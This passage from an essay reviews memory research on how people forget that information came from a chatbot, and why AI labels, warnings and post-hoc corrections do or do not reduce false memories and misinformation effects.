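People could try to protect themselves by giving less weight to anything a chatbot told them, but to do this later, they would have to remember which information came from a chatbot.

People often don't remember whether something they read came from an AI or a person. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 German speakers to imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with text by AI and three with text by people, and then took a surprise test. Using a statistical model to separate memory from lucky guesses, the researchers estimated that participants had a 79% chance of recognising a statement. When participants had forgotten which website a statement came from, their estimated chance of remembering the type of source was zero for AI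 sites and 12% for human sites. They hardly remembered the individual websites either, so they may have paid no attention to sources of any kind.

Labels help less than one might expect. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (October 2026), 58.5% of the people who had seen a label naming AI as the source later answered that the text had no source, and only about 35% correctly named AI. People even lose track of AI's part in their own work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them up, sometimes with AI and sometimes alone, and later misremembered which they had done with its help.

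A low opinion of the source may not do much to protect people from false memories. In *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory*, the psychologist Yi Shao (2026) had people learn a short story and then answer an interviewer's questions, some of which contained false information. Participants thought less of interviewers who stated falsehoods outright, but their opinion of the interviewer was unrelated to how accurate their memories were. Interviewers who only implied something false got better ratings and still caused errors. In the robbery experiment, too, how trustworthy people found the AI did not predict how many false memories they had.

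### Warnings beforehand and corrections afterwards

Warnings have worked a little better in research on human sources than they did in the robot experiments. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis in which warnings given after the misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half on average. Some studies found no benefit, while others found that a warning removed the effect completely. Warnings about specific items worked better than general ones, and warnings given in advance tended to wear off after a long delay. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 309 people watched four similar surveillance videos and were later given false details. A warning afterwards made them less likely to accept those details in a recognition test.

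The robot's warnings may have failed because they were weak. The robot expressed reservations about a word, so the word could still have been right. A researcher who tells people that they have received false information gives them a much better reason to search their memories.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested warnings specifically about AI. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article, which the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, defending trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. After a one-minute puzzle, participants rated how far they agreed with statements based on the theory.

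The article influenced people about as much when its byline named ChatGPT as when it named a human author. Adding ChatGPT's usual disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", made no difference. Other participants first read a passage explaining that AI can reflect human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

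In the second experiment, the researchers added invented experts and statistics to the article. This time, some participants then read a correction, which explained that the evidence was largely wrong and listed criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence. People who got both the warning and the correction held about the same views as people who had never read the article.

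The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations and the warning by 0.25. That difference could easily be chance, so the results don't show that only corrections work. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read only the warning were suspicious but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. The experiment measured agreement with a disputed theory a few minutes after reading, so it is better evidence about reasoning than about memory.

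Corrections seem to work best when they repeat the falsehood to people who have already heard it. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, people who read fictional news stories relied less on a retracted claim if the correction explicitly reminded them of it. Golebiewski and boyd warned that debunking a rumour can spread it, but that risk applies to people who have not heard the rumour yet.

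This creates a practical problem for chatbots, because somebody has to know who received the false answer. After the conspiracy conversations, Costello and colleagues could correct each participant within minutes because they had the transcript. Outside an experiment, usually only the company has the transcript. If a company learned that its chatbot had given Arizona voters the wrong deadline for confirming a signature, it could send a correction to the users who had asked. A general disclaimer under every answer would cost less, but the evidence suggests it would do little.

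### Practice with a fact-checking chatbot

Checking news with a reliable chatbot may not make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but by the fourth week they did 15.3% worse on the new items than at the start.

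Rani and colleagues warn that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. Participants judged some items alone before each conversation, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly over the month. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered that accuracy too. The drop after the conversations might instead come from tiredness, or from a habit of waiting for the chatbot's view that wears off between sessions. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how much scores would have fallen without it.

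At the least, the month of practice did not make people better. The researchers had also removed six items that the chatbot misjudged during testing, so participants practised with an unusually reliable assistant. Someone who learns to depend on such an assistant may be less prepared when it is wrong.

### Answers to ordinary questions

Most of the memory experiments start with something people have seen or read, which the machine then misreports. A person who asks a chatbot when a museum opens has no earlier memory to distort, because the false answer is the first thing they learn about the subject. The trivia experiment by Metzger and colleagues is closer to this situation than the one with the robbery video. People recognised most of the statements but did not remember where they had come from, so a user might remember the wrong opening hours as something they had always known.

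The experiments also cannot show whether people remember confabulations better than retrieval errors or deliberate lies. In the robot and chatbot experiments, every falsehood was deliberate because the researchers chose what the machine would say. Participants saw only the words, and the same sentence should leave the same memory whatever produced it. The three kinds of falsehood could still differ in what accompanies them. A retrieval error may come with a link to a page containing the same claim, and a confabulated court case comes with many convincing details. Someone who controls a system prompt can make a chatbot repeat a lie in every conversation. Of these features, repetition is the only one that memory researchers have already shown to matter.

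No study seems to have followed false memories from a chatbot for more than a week, though that is long enough for a witness to sign a statement containing them. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and other human persuaders, the AI's effect on political opinions had mostly faded about ten months later. False memories may fade too, but people who no longer know where a detail came from have little reason to question it.
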